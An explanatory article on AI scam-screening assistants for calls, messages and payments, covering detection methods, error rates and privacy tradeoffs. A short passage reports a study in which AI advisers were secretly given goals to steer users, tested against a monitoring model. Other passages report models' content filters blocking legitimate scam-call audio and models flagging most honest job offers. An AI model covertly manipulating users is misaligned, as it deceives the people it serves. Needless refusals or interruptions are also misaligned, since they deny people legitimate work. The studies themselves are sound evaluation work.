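# Protective AI that reads your communications to defend you from scams and manipulation

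## What a protective screening assistant is and why it reads

A screening assistant is software that examines a person's messages, calls or payments to protect them from fraud or manipulation. The email spam filter is the most familiar example. Newer assistants listen to live phone calls, read chats for signs of a con, or assess a bank transfer in the seconds before the money leaves. The operator is the company or public body that runs the assistant and sets its rules. Manipulation means influence that works by misrepresenting facts or by exploiting biases and pressure. It does not include persuasion by reasons, however insistent.

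Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a post promoting the scam protections on Android phones, describes one such rescue. Majik B., an IT professional in Sunnyvale, California, took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked correct, and the caller knew his name and address and had a plausible story about a suspicious charge. Majik B. knew how these scams work but still stayed on the line longer than he normally would. Then his phone, which was analysing the conversation, displayed a scam warning. He hung up, opened his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. The anecdote is Google's own, and one rescue cannot show how often such warnings are right. It does show that the evidence of a scam lay in the conversation, since real banks also ring customers about suspicious charges, from numbers that look just like this one, and know their names.

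### From message to alarm in five steps

Whatever it screens, a screening assistant works through the same sequence:

1. Collect. The assistant takes in the text of a message, the audio of a call, or the amount and recipient of a payment.
2. Classify. A model turns that material into a score for how likely a scam is.
3. Compare. The assistant checks the score against a threshold, a cut-off that the operator has chosen.
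4. Act. Above the threshold it warns the user, blocks the message, holds the payment or tells someone else.
5. Learn. The operator uses what happened next to correct the model.

Google's call screening is one example of a protective screening assistant. The help page *Use Scam Detection* describes a feature that runs during calls that could be scams and alerts the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration if a scam is highly likely. The user then taps "Not a scam" or "End call". Google adds that the feature will miss some scam calls and that scammers keep changing their tactics.

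Learning from users' reports is harder for a screening assistant than for a spam filter. A spam filter gets corrections quickly because thousands of people may receive the same email and report it within the hour. Someone in the middle of being conned may tap "Not a scam" and sincerely give the wrong answer. Victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what happened, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body. The assistant's best training examples therefore arrive late, and some never arrive. Reporting also involves sharing private information. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that when a user reports a text conversation, the sender's details and recent messages go to Google and to phone carriers.

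### Why checking the sender is not enough

This kind of screening is most needed against authorised payment scams, which British banks call "authorised push payment fraud". The victim is deceived into sending the money personally, so the payment looks genuine to the bank. In an unauthorised fraud, a thief uses stolen card details or a stolen password, and the bank can look for signs such as the wrong device, the wrong country or a strange pattern of purchases. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, and losses from it fell by 5%. Losses from authorised scams rose by 19% in the same year, to £576.4 million across 248,070 cases, according to UK Finance.

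The pattern holds beyond Britain. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) and the European Banking Authority reported that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into starting the transfers. Manipulation of the payer made up more than half of credit transfer fraud by value, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

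Older defences mostly check who is calling or writing. The simplest is a blocklist, a list of numbers or addresses that earlier victims have reported. Blocklists can stop a large volume of scam calls and messages. Truecaller, a caller-identification app, now links the numbers that belong to one criminal operation and blocks them all once it has confirmed one. This change raised the number of calls and messages it blocks each week from 60 million to 115 million, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Truecaller blocks fraud rings with new scam system*. A typical ring has about 26 numbers, but the largest that Truecaller has found had almost 45,000. This method still needs one confirmed number to start from, so it misses new numbers that have not been reported or linked to a known ring. Scammers also falsify the number on the victim's screen, or change numbers before enough complaints build up,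 as Google's *What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls?* (2025) points out.

Sender checks try to establish that a number or address is real. In the United States, phone companies use the STIR/SHAKEN standards. The company that puts a call onto the network signs it cryptographically and grades how much it knows about the caller. The top grade, A, means that the company can identify its customer and has verified that customer's link to the number. A fraudster who has rented a number properly could get an A. The *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, acknowledges that authentication helps people know whether a number is fake but often doesn't tell them who is calling.

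Email has the same gap. Its sender check, DMARC, lets the owner of a domain name (the part of an address after the @ sign) tell receiving servers what to do with mail that falsely carries that domain. It does not address lookalike domains or misuse of the display name beside the address, according to *DMARCbis* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF. The finished standard, which IETF published in May 2026, still lists display name attacks among its security considerations. In many invoice scams, the criminal has broken into a supplier's real email account, so every check on the sender passes.

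When a scammer manipulates a customer into making a payment, the customer logs in on their usual phone with the right password and confirms the payment when the bank asks. UK Finance says criminals use this manipulation to get past banks' controls, so monitoring devices and transactions is no longer enough.

Some defences work without judging what anyone says. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Android phones now hang up on some callers who impersonate banks. The phones also block access to developer options, a settings menu that scammers exploit, while the user is talking to an unknown contact. These measures suit scams with a recognisable false identity or technical step, but a growing share of the losses comes from scams that have neither.

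UK Finance sorts authorised scams by whether the money reached the person the victim meant to pay. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a solicitor, for example, but a criminal supplies different account details. Majik B.'s call looked like another scam of this kind, bank impersonation, in which the caller typically tells the customer to move money to a "safe account". British cases of police and bank impersonation fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. Banks can check that the payee's name matches the account, and a warning on the payment screen may contradict the caller's story. In "malicious payee" scams, the money reaches the intended payee, but the fund does not exist or the partner is pretending. Victims lost £437 million to these scams in 2025, about three quarters of all authorised losses, including £221.5 million to investment scams. A victim who believes in the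 payee is likely to continue despite a warning. In the United States, too, investment fraud was the costliest category that the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, recorded for 2025, at $8.6 billion.

These scams are even harder to detect because they develop slowly. Bulk spam is exposed by repetition, since the same message goes to millions of people, but a romance scam is a private correspondence with one person that may run for weeks before anyone mentions money. British victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, at roughly £640 a payment. To a bank, the fifth such transfer to the same person looks routine. Google describes a related scheme, romance baiting, in which a long courtship leads to a fake investment, and says that it lacks the typical warning signs because the manipulation is gradual. Each message may look harmless on its own, so an assistant has to follow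 the conversation as it develops to detect the scam, which means reading a good deal of it.

### Counting the mistakes

An assistant that reads your communications can still misjudge them. A false positive is an alarm raised on something legitimate, and it can do harm even when nobody loses money. In a 2023 Google survey of 551 American adults, 31% said they had missed at least one important call in the previous three months because of a mistaken spam label. To judge any screening assistant, a buyer or regulator needs four further measures, which are easier to distinguish in a table of counts. As an illustration, suppose an assistant screens 100,000 calls, of which 100 are scams.

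| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scam calls | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate calls | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All calls | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all calls that are scams (here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%). Recall is the share of scams that trigger an alarm (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate calls that trigger an alarm (999 out of 99,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of alarms that concern scams (90 out of 1,089, or about 8%).

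A vendor could truthfully advertise this product as catching 90% of scams while misjudging only 1% of honest calls. Its user would find that eleven alarms in twelve were wrong. The cause is the base rate. Honest calls outnumber scams so heavily that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Real base rates can be very low. Fraud of all kinds came to about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, by the ECB's figures, which is one euro in every 50,000. (The share by number of payments may differ.)

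An assistant can raise fewer false alarms by screening only the calls most likely to be scams. If all 100 scams came from strangers, and strangers made only 10,000 of the calls, an assistant that ignored saved contacts would raise 99 false alarms instead of 999. Nearly half its alarms would then be right, with no improvement in the model. But it would miss any scam that came from a saved contact.

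### Where screening assistants run today

Mail providers screen for spam and phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to extract passwords or money), and many companies add a gateway that scans mail before it reaches employees. Banks score payments for fraud risk as customers make them. Telecom operators label or block suspicious calls, and in Britain mobile networks also send banks real-time signals that help identify scams. Google offers scam detection for calls on its Pixel phones in 15 markets, and some Samsung Galaxy phones have it in the United States, Canada, India and Japan (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*). Google has also announced scam detection for chat notifications on many other Android phones (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*). Microsoft is adding a feature to its Teams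 workplace software that analyses calls for signs of social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines (Endicott, 2026, *That Teams caller claiming to be IT could soon trigger an AI scam warning*).

### The guardian's own access

The main difficulty with all these systems is that they must collect the sensitive material they exist to protect. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes software that would answer websites' consent requests on a user's behalf, and he acknowledges that it would need sensitive data about the user's behaviour, which creates a privacy risk of its own. A screening assistant needs more than browsing habits. It may hear a customer read out an account number or tell a new partner about an illness, and it hears the other person too. Most of what it takes in has nothing to do with fraud. In the table above, the assistant processes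 999 legitimate calls for every scam.

Five tensions follow from this. Privacy conflicts with detection, because an assistant that reads more of a conversation is more likely to recognise a con but also exposes more of both people's lives. False alarms increase when the operator lowers the threshold to catch more scams, and a user who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may also dismiss an accurate warning. An assistant that can block a call or hold a payment risks paternalism, because it can stop an adult who knowingly takes a chance as well as one who has been deceived. Access becomes concentrated, because an operator that can screen millions of people's conversations could use them for other purposes or be pressured to do so. Scammers adapt, because they can buy the same phones as their victims and rewrite a script until no warning appears.

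## How software recognises a scam or a manipulative message

Engineers have built classifiers, the models that produce a screening assistant's scores, in three main ways. The oldest is to count words. A later method is to compare each message with its sender's usual behaviour, and a bank can apply the same idea to payments. The newest is to use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to judge what the other person in a conversation is trying to achieve. Word counting is nearly thirty years old, but it is still the easiest way to see how a classifier weighs evidence.

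### Counting words

Early junk-mail filters used rules that users wrote by hand and had to adjust constantly as the junk changed. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) proposed instead a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from mail already sorted into junk and legitimate.

The calculation begins with the prior odds, which are the base rate written as odds. Suppose they are 1 to 1,000. For each term in the message the filter has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the term appears in scams than in honest messages. Say the message contains "gift card" (40 times as common in scams), "urgent" (10 times) and "Thursday" (half as common). The filter multiplies these together:

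1/1,000 × 40 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.2

Odds of 0.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. The evidence has multiplied the odds by 200, but the message is still probably honest.

The method is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, but in real messages "urgent" and "immediately" often appear together. If "immediately" also has a ratio of 10, the filter multiplies the odds by 10 again and gets 2, a probability of 67%, although the extra word added almost no information. Sahami and colleagues doubted that the probabilities were accurate for this reason. They set the threshold for junk at 99.9%, because losing a real email is far worse for a user than seeing an unwanted one.

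They trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk (recall), and 97.1% of what it flagged was junk (precision). Then they added about 35 phrases and 20 features unrelated to wording, such as the sender's type of domain and the time of day. Recall rose to 98.3% and precision to 100%. Even in 1998, much of the improvement came from information outside the text. But 88% of the messages in the collection were junk, which makes high precision much easier to reach than it would be for rare scams.

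The technique caught on slowly. One filter from the same year, by Pantel and Lin, caught 92% of spam but flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham suggested in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that such results explained the lack of interest. In his earlier *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reported that his own filter missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000, with no false positives. It counted words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate emails, doubling the legitimate counts to help avoid flagging legitimate mail. It then scored each new message on the fifteen words that most strongly indicated either spam or legitimate mail.

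Graham was filtering only his own mail, which helped a lot. He programmed in Lisp, a language no spammer ever mentioned, so the word worked almost like a password. One spam got through because it happened to be full of programming terms. His formula also assumes that a message is as likely to be spam as not. That is harmless when about half of a person's mail is spam, but in the example above it would make the three terms give a probability of 99.5% instead of 17%.

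### Learning what is normal for a sender

Word counting works on bulk spam because spam has to contain a sales pitch. It has far fewer telltale words to count in an email that opens "Joe, are you available for something urgent?" That line comes from a real business email compromise, an attack in which a criminal impersonates a colleague, often the chief executive, to get money or information. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, examined 3,000 such attacks and found that about 60% contained no link and nearly half asked outright for a wire transfer.

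Their detector, BEC-Guard, looks for a mismatch between the message and the organisation's own history. It splits the job into two stages.

The first stage checks how often the sender's name has appeared with this email address, whether replies would go to a different address, and how common the name is, since two people may both be Jane Smith. It does not use the text of the message. Some mismatches are innocent, because employees write from personal accounts and web services send notifications in their names. On its own, this stage caught every attack in the test, but only 11.7% of the messages it flagged were attacks.

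Only the emails that fail this check go on to the second stage, which examines the content. One model compares the wording with labelled examples, giving most weight to terms that are frequent in the message but rare in other mail. Another checks links and treats obscure or newly registered websites as suspicious. Although a link to a small, obscure website would be weak evidence of an attack in ordinary mail, it is strong evidence when the sender already looks like an impostor. With both stages, precision rose to 98.2% and recall was 96.9%. The system raised one false alarm in about 5.3 million emails, on a dataset in which fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack.

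The recall figure may be too high, because Cidon and colleagues found the attacks for their test by searching for employees' names on unfamiliar addresses, which would have missed other kinds of attack. In five organisations that had reported missed attacks, BEC-Guard made 60 correct detections in a month and missed five attacks that administrators reported. Two of those five impersonated someone outside the company. In the main test it also missed a request for gift card details, because no earlier attack in its training data had asked for them. A filter can learn a likelihood ratio of 40 for "gift card" only after enough victims have received such requests.

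BEC-Guard also assumes that the criminal is writing from outside. If the criminal has taken over a colleague's real account, the name and address match. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, built a detector for this case using 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. They found that 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent their phishing emails to at least 25 people. So the detector counts the recipients and measures how closely the group resembles any set of people that an employee wrote to in the past month. An email to 200 people who have never shared a message therefore looks more unusual than one to the whole sales team.

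The detector also checks for about 150 phrases common in phishing and for links to rarely visited websites. When Ho and colleagues examined which features mattered, the rarity of the link had a weight of 0.42 out of 1, the number of recipients 0.34, and the suspicious phrases only 0.06.

On later emails, the detector found 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It wrongly flagged 316 of 87 million emails, a false positive rate of 0.00036%. Attacks were so rare that these false alarms still outnumbered the correct ones, so precision was only 23.3%. A security team could tolerate that, because most of the organisations had ten or fewer false alarms in four months. The same precision would be harder to accept in a warning that interrupts someone's phone call.

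Neither detector covers the invoice scam in which a criminal takes over a supplier's email account and sends one customer new bank details. The customer often hears from that supplier, and the email may contain no link. Its most unusual feature is the new account number, which the customer's bank can assess better.

### Scoring a payment

A bank's payment model checks for much the same kinds of signs in a transfer. It checks whether the customer has paid this account before, how the amount compares with their usual payments, and whether they have just emptied a savings account or raised their transfer limit. The bank that receives the money can check the account it goes into. A newly opened account that takes in transfers from strangers and passes them on within minutes probably belongs to a money launderer. The model learns how much weight to give each sign from past payments, which the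 bank labels as fraudulent or legitimate once complaints have come in.

The spam filter's arithmetic also applies to payments. In an invented example, the prior odds that a payment is a scam are 1 to 10,000. A new payee multiplies the odds by 20, and an amount far above the customer's norm multiplies them by 15. That gives odds of 0.03, or a probability of about 3%, which is too low to justify stopping the payment. Now suppose the phone network tells the bank that the customer is on a long call from an unfamiliar number, which multiplies the odds by 10. The probability rises to about 23%. Combining sources of evidence makes the case stronger, but multiplying their ratios assumes that they are independent. A new payee and a large amount often occur together in legitimate payments, such as a house deposit sent to a solicitor, so multiplying their ratios exaggerates the risk, as it did with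 "urgent" and "immediately".

Romance scams become harder for payment scoring to detect over time, because each payment makes the next look more normal. The bank's best chance to catch one is therefore the first transfer, which may be small. Banks generally keep their models' features and error rates confidential, so outsiders cannot precisely compare payment scoring with email detectors.

### Judging what a conversation is for

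The story that persuaded a customer to pay is in the calls and messages, not the bank's records. Language models can process that story without a list of suspicious words. They can recognise requests for gift cards, cryptocurrency or a "refundable tax bond" as the same tactic, in which a stranger finds a reason for the victim to hand over money. In 2019, BEC-Guard's designers considered early neural methods for representing word meanings but rejected them as requiring too much computing power.

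Language models now score very well on complete, clearly labelled calls. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trained a fairly small Korean model, with 10.8 billion parameters, on the stages of phone scams. The model scored 0.98 out of 1 on detecting scams and outperformed OpenAI's general model GPT-4o overall. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) reported precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.98 from uncorrected automatic transcripts. Its dataset had only 100 calls, so these scores may not hold on a larger, messier one.

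The Turkish study also found that models did worse when they received the audio itself, mainly because their content filters blocked calls with swearing, threats or fake police officers, which are common in real scams. A developer who builds an assistant on a general-purpose model needs to check whether it will process such calls.

Language models can also flag legitimate messages as scams. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 a mixture of synthetic scam messages and legitimate ones, and it flagged 17.2% of the legitimate messages. They then added retrieval, a step that looks up relevant material before the model answers. The model first extracts the message's main features, such as its tone and what the sender asks the reader to do. The system uses these features to search a collection of confirmed scams, and can also search a company's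 own policies. It adds the results to the prompt alongside the message, and the model returns a score and an explanation.

With retrieval, false positives fell to 3.5% and missed scams fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. An operator can add a new scam to the collection the same afternoon, without retraining anything, but Chan and Chan did not test this on newly emerging scams. Retrieval also depends on the quality of the stored examples, and their published samples suggest reason for caution. Several are near-copies of each other, and one entry labelled a scam tells the reader that the bank has blocked a transfer and asks them to review recent activity, much as a real bank would.

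### Judging before the conversation ends

Detecting a scam after the call ends is of little use to someone who has already sent the money. Detecting it during the call is harder, partly because the training data label whole calls as fraudulent without marking the sentence where the fraud became apparent. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a speech model trained on whole-call labels that updates its score as each stretch of audio comes in. In the scam call used as an illustration, the score rose sharply only at particular remarks, with apparently harmless talk in between. The model ran faster than real time. Breaking the call into short windows made the running score possible but did little for accuracy over the whole call.

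Suitable conversations are also scarce, but victims' written reports are plentiful. EARS, the system described in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), therefore first learns to recognise types of scam from a large collection of incident reports, then adapts to customer-service conversations in which people describe what is happening to them. The opening minutes of those conversations are mostly greetings and identity checks, and customers often remember events in fragments.

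Tracking how far a scam has progressed is a separate skill from spotting suspicious remarks. *PreScam* (2026) gave models the first part of scam conversations and tested whether they could tell how close each one was to its end. BERT, a small and much older kind of language model, ranked the conversations most accurately after being trained for the task, scoring 83.4 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is a perfect ranking. The larger general-purpose models could write a plausible next message from the scammer but often missed the point at which the scam was escalating.

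### A test in live conversations

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), which tested five language models as advisers to people renting a home online. It examined whether the models find what is wrong with a deal or just react to language that sounds like a scam.

Xu and colleagues described each rental deal as a chain of trust with four links: the contact is who they claim to be, they control this particular property, there is enough independent evidence for what they say, and the money and documents go through an authorised channel. Each scam broke exactly one link. The researchers invented 20 rental settings and wrote one honest version and four scam versions of each. They then worded every version, including the honest ones, in three ways: with pressure and urgency, in neutral language, and in polished professional language.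 This produced 300 conversations, 240 of them scams.

Each model received the conversation in stages and, at up to five points, had to choose "continue", "verify", "warn" or "stop". It also had to name the broken link, if there was one. Any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention. In a separate test, the same models received the complete transcript and gave one answer.

| Model | Intervened in scams, live | Found the broken link, live | Found the broken link, full transcript | Intervened in honest cases, live |
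|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% |

The live figures for the broken link count only a model's first intervention, so a model that stayed silent got no credit.

The models performed very differently. Qwen, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, never objected to anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of the 240 scams, always before the contact asked for documents and a fee, and wrongly intervened in one of the 60 honest cases. No model ever actively endorsed a harmful request, but this is little reassurance because Qwen met that standard by saying "continue" every time.

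All the models that ever intervened did so less often when given the full transcript than in the live test. Claude's rate fell from 96.3% to about 72%, and GPT-4o's from 55.4% to about 28%. This is probably partly because the live test gave a model five chances to object and the transcript test only one. The extra chances also led to false alarms, with GPT-4o intervening in 12 of the 60 honest cases live and in none from the full transcript.

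Only GPT-4o was clearly better at finding the broken link from the full transcript, but it also named a broken link in all 60 honest conversations. This weakens the result, because a model that always reports a fault will sometimes name the right one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini also often identified the fault in a real scam but still chose "continue". An operator who tests only the diagnosis could miss that the user would get no warning in these cases.

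Urgent wording clearly affected Llama, which intervened in 32.5% of scams with overtly suspicious language but only 17.5% of those in neutral language, though the underlying facts were identical. Claude found the right link in 81.3% of cases under all three styles. It also left nearly all the honest conversations alone, including the urgent ones, so it can't have been reacting only to tone.

Even so, the stronger models usually failed to identify the problem in one type of scam, where the contact really does work for the letting company but the company's records assign the flat to a different team. Claude intervened in 51 of the 60 cases of this type but correctly identified the problem in only 16. GPT-4o intervened in 15 and identified it in none. A wrong diagnosis could harm the renter, because if the assistant says to check whether the contact is a genuine employee, the renter will find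 the name in the staff directory and feel reassured.

Xu and colleagues then tried the same method on job offers, with 80 scams and 20 honest cases, and false-positive rates rose sharply. Claude intervened in 85% of the honest conversations, GPT-4o in 70%, Qwen in 80% and Llama in all of them. GPT-4.1-mini raised no false alarms, but it let more than half of the scams reach the harmful request. The sample of honest cases is small, and some interventions may have been mild advice to verify an employer. Still, a jump from 1 in 60 to 17 in 20 is too large to attribute to chance. A vendor's results on rental scams are therefore weak evidence of how often the same product will interrupt a job interview.

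These conversations were synthetic, and the scammer never changed tactics in response to the model. The models also received the relevant official records, whereas a phone assistant would usually have to find the staff directory itself or do without it. However, the test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and stronger models are now available. The scores are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as a limit on what language models can do.

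### Why manipulation is harder to label

All the systems described so far learn from cases that somebody could eventually check, for instance by finding that the account belonged to a criminal or that the "landlord" had no right to let the flat. The examples in a dataset of manipulation often can't be checked against a fact like this.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) follows El-Sayed and colleagues in distinguishing manipulation from rational persuasion. It treats deception as manipulation intended to create a false belief.

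The distinction is fairly clear in theory but hard to apply to a transcript. An estate agent might write, "Two other buyers are viewing this afternoon." This is useful information if the buyers exist and manipulation if the agent made them up, but the words are the same either way. Other cases involve no factual claim. "If you loved me, you'd lend me the money" might be part of a long campaign of pressure or a clumsy remark in an argument, and two sensible people reading the same exchange could label it differently.

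Such disagreement limits what any score can mean. A common way to measure it is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance. As an illustration, suppose each annotator labels 70% of conversations as manipulative, and they agree on 80% of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

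(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means that annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict. If two annotators agree with each other 80% of the time, a model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time has done as well as the other annotator. A model that reaches 95% may just have learned the first annotator's personal habits. A buyer who sees a high accuracy figure for manipulation detection should therefore ask how often the human annotators agreed with each other.

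In an experiment with a monitoring model, Wachowiak and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden goal and others none, so they knew which conversations involved an attempt to steer the user. The monitor still misjudged honest advice. In a hiring exercise, it too often mistook a frank discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. In an investment exercise, it treated an honest adviser's focus on the best expected return as potentially manipulative.

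An assistant that screens for fraud can avoid some of these judgements by asking narrower questions with checkable answers, such as whether the caller has asked for secrecy, whether the account name matches, and whether the company's published number leads to the same person. These questions help much less with a controlling partner or a pushy salesperson who has told no lies, where the assistant has little evidence except tone and context.

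## Deciding how much the assistant should read

An assistant can detect some scams only by following a conversation for weeks. Others involve a false phone number or account name, which software can catch without reading the conversation. The operator can choose the assistant's level of access, from just numbers and names to everything a person reads and writes.

| What the assistant reads | What it can catch | What it misses | What it reveals |
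|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, account names, phone settings | Faked bank numbers, swapped account details, attempts to take over a phone | Scammers whom the victim means to pay | Who contacts or pays whom, and when |
| Links | Fake login and payment pages | Scams without a link | Sites that a person uses or receives links to |
| Single messages | Texts about unpaid tolls or parcels | Slow scams in which each message looks harmless | Appointments, passcodes, family news |
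| Whole conversations | Investment and romance scams as they develop | Scams that move to an app it can't read | Both people's private lives |
| Voices | Cloned voices, known criminals | New criminals using their own voices | The identity of the speaker |
| Conversations and bank data | A suspicious call followed by an unusual transfer | Payments through another bank | A person's finances alongside their contacts |
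| Everything | Possibly all of these | Unknown, because nobody has tested it | Almost everything |

The order is approximate, because a full record of someone's calls, including those to a divorce lawyer or a helpline, may reveal more than the text of one message.

### Protection that reads no content

Majik B.'s phone caught the fake bank call by analysing the conversation. His bank could have exposed it without anyone listening, because the bank knew that it wasn't calling him. Google announced a feature based on this idea, called verified financial calls, in May 2026 and included it in its October package of scam protections. Liderman (2026), in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, sets out how it works:

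1. A call arrives from a number that appears to belong to the customer's bank.
2. Android asks the bank's app whether the bank is making the call. The customer must already have installed the app and signed in.
3. If the app confirms that the bank isn't calling, Android ends the call.

Banks can also register numbers they never call from, such as a helpline that only takes incoming calls. Android hangs up on any call that appears to come from one of these numbers.

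Google's descriptions differ on what happens if the app gives no clear answer. Liderman writes that Android hangs up when the app confirms that there is no call. Google's help page *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says that Android hangs up when the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. If the bank's server were down, a scammer would get through under the first rule, while the second might cut off the bank's real fraud team. A bank should find out which rule applies before it joins.

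The feature works only for participating banks, starting with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. It also does nothing about a scammer who calls from an ordinary number and claims to work for the bank.

A similar check covers calls that appear to come from friends and family, whose voices scammers can now clone. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes it as a digital handshake. When a contact rings, their phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation. If the confirmation is missing, the user's phone queries the contact's phone and warns the user if it replies that no call is in progress. The quality of the imitation doesn't matter, because the phone never analyses the voice. However, both people need Google's phone app, and the check can't help if the caller uses a new number and says, "Mum, I've lost my phone." Sharma reports that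 the feature has flagged more than a million suspected fake calls since June, but that figure doesn't show how many were fake.

Banks can make an equivalent check on an account. Since 9 October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. The payer enters both, and the payer's bank sends them to the payee's bank, according to Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee*. The payee's bank replies with a match, a close match or no match, and the payer decides whether to continue. The check reveals a little about the payee, because the reply for a close match, such as the same words in a different order, includes the account holder's full name, according to PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026).

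Checking a payee's name against the account number is well suited to invoice scams in which a criminal keeps a supplier's name but substitutes a different account number. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that the Latvian central bank's service handled 57.4 million checks between October 2025 and February 2026. In a survey that February, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed such checks, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Those transfers may include typing errors, so the survey doesn't show how much fraud the checks stopped. The European scheme is widely adopted, with 2,768 payment providers by April 2026, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026).

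In other phone scams, the caller persuades the victim to install an app or change a setting, and the app then steals passwords or operates the phone. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) lists three actions that Android blocks during a call with someone outside the user's contacts: turning off its malware scanner, installing an app from an unvetted source for the first time, and granting accessibility permissions, which can let a malicious app control the phone. To apply these rules, the phone needs to know only that a call is in progress and that the user hasn't saved the number.

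Android also displays a warning when a user on such a call is sharing their screen and opens a participating banking app, and it makes the user wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* credits the British pilot with helping thousands of users end potentially costly calls. It doesn't report how many of those calls were from honest callers, such as a grandson helping with an online payment.

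### Scams that these checks can't stop

A name check can't stop "malicious payee" scams, because the account belongs to the payee the victim named. Fraud in Britain is concentrated in these scams, according to Payment Expert (2026). Checks on phone calls also have limited reach, because 66% of authorised scams in Britain start online, according to Financial Planning Today.

The remaining scams vary widely in frequency and in loss per case. UK Finance (2026) reports that purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, made up 71% of British cases in 2025 and cost £118.1 million, or roughly £670 a case. Investment scams made up only 6% of cases but cost about £14,900 each. Losses rose that year by 40% for investment scams and 23% for romance scams.

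Losses from impersonation of banks, police and other organisations fell by 12%. Checks that don't read content are best suited to stopping this type of scam, although the fall came before Google launched verified financial calls. An operator that uses only these checks will mainly protect people against a shrinking part of the problem.

### Links and single messages

Letting the assistant read links gives it modestly more access. Pogorelec reports that Google's October package includes an optional setting that uses live information from the web to assess unfamiliar links before the user opens them. This could catch a fake bank page too new for any blocklist. It would miss most of the business email compromise attacks that Cidon and colleagues examined, because those contained no link.

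Links can also reveal more private information than they appear to. An address may name a clinic or a dating site, and a password-reset link may contain a code that gives anyone who has it access to the account. An assistant can often limit this exposure by checking only the site's name and discarding the rest of the address.

A classifier can detect some scams from a single message, such as a text that demands payment for an unpaid toll and supplies a link. According to Kleidermacher, Google's message screening first focused on parcel and job scams, and by May 2025 it also covered scams involving toll fees, cryptocurrency, gift cards and technical support. To find these texts, the assistant also has to read appointment reminders, one-time passcodes and messages from family. If it checks each message separately, it still misses a con that begins with "Sorry, wrong number" and a friendly chat.

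### Whole conversations

Scams that open with a wrong-number message justify letting an assistant follow a conversation, but an operator can still limit which conversations it reads. The October package offers a more powerful analysis of message context only for conversations with unknown senders, which excludes most exchanges between friends. However, a romance scammer doesn't stay unknown for long. If the victim saves the number in the first week, an assistant that ignores saved contacts will stop reading before anyone mentions money. The assistant could instead treat a contact as unknown for several months after the user saves it.

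Google's Call Screen instead has the assistant talk to an unknown caller before the user picks up. According to Sharma, on the newest Pixel phones in the United States it can now ask follow-up questions if the caller is vague, and the user can read a live transcript before deciding whether to answer. The assistant hears the caller's explanation but nothing the user might say in reply. A scammer with a good story could still get through, and screening offers no protection once the user answers.

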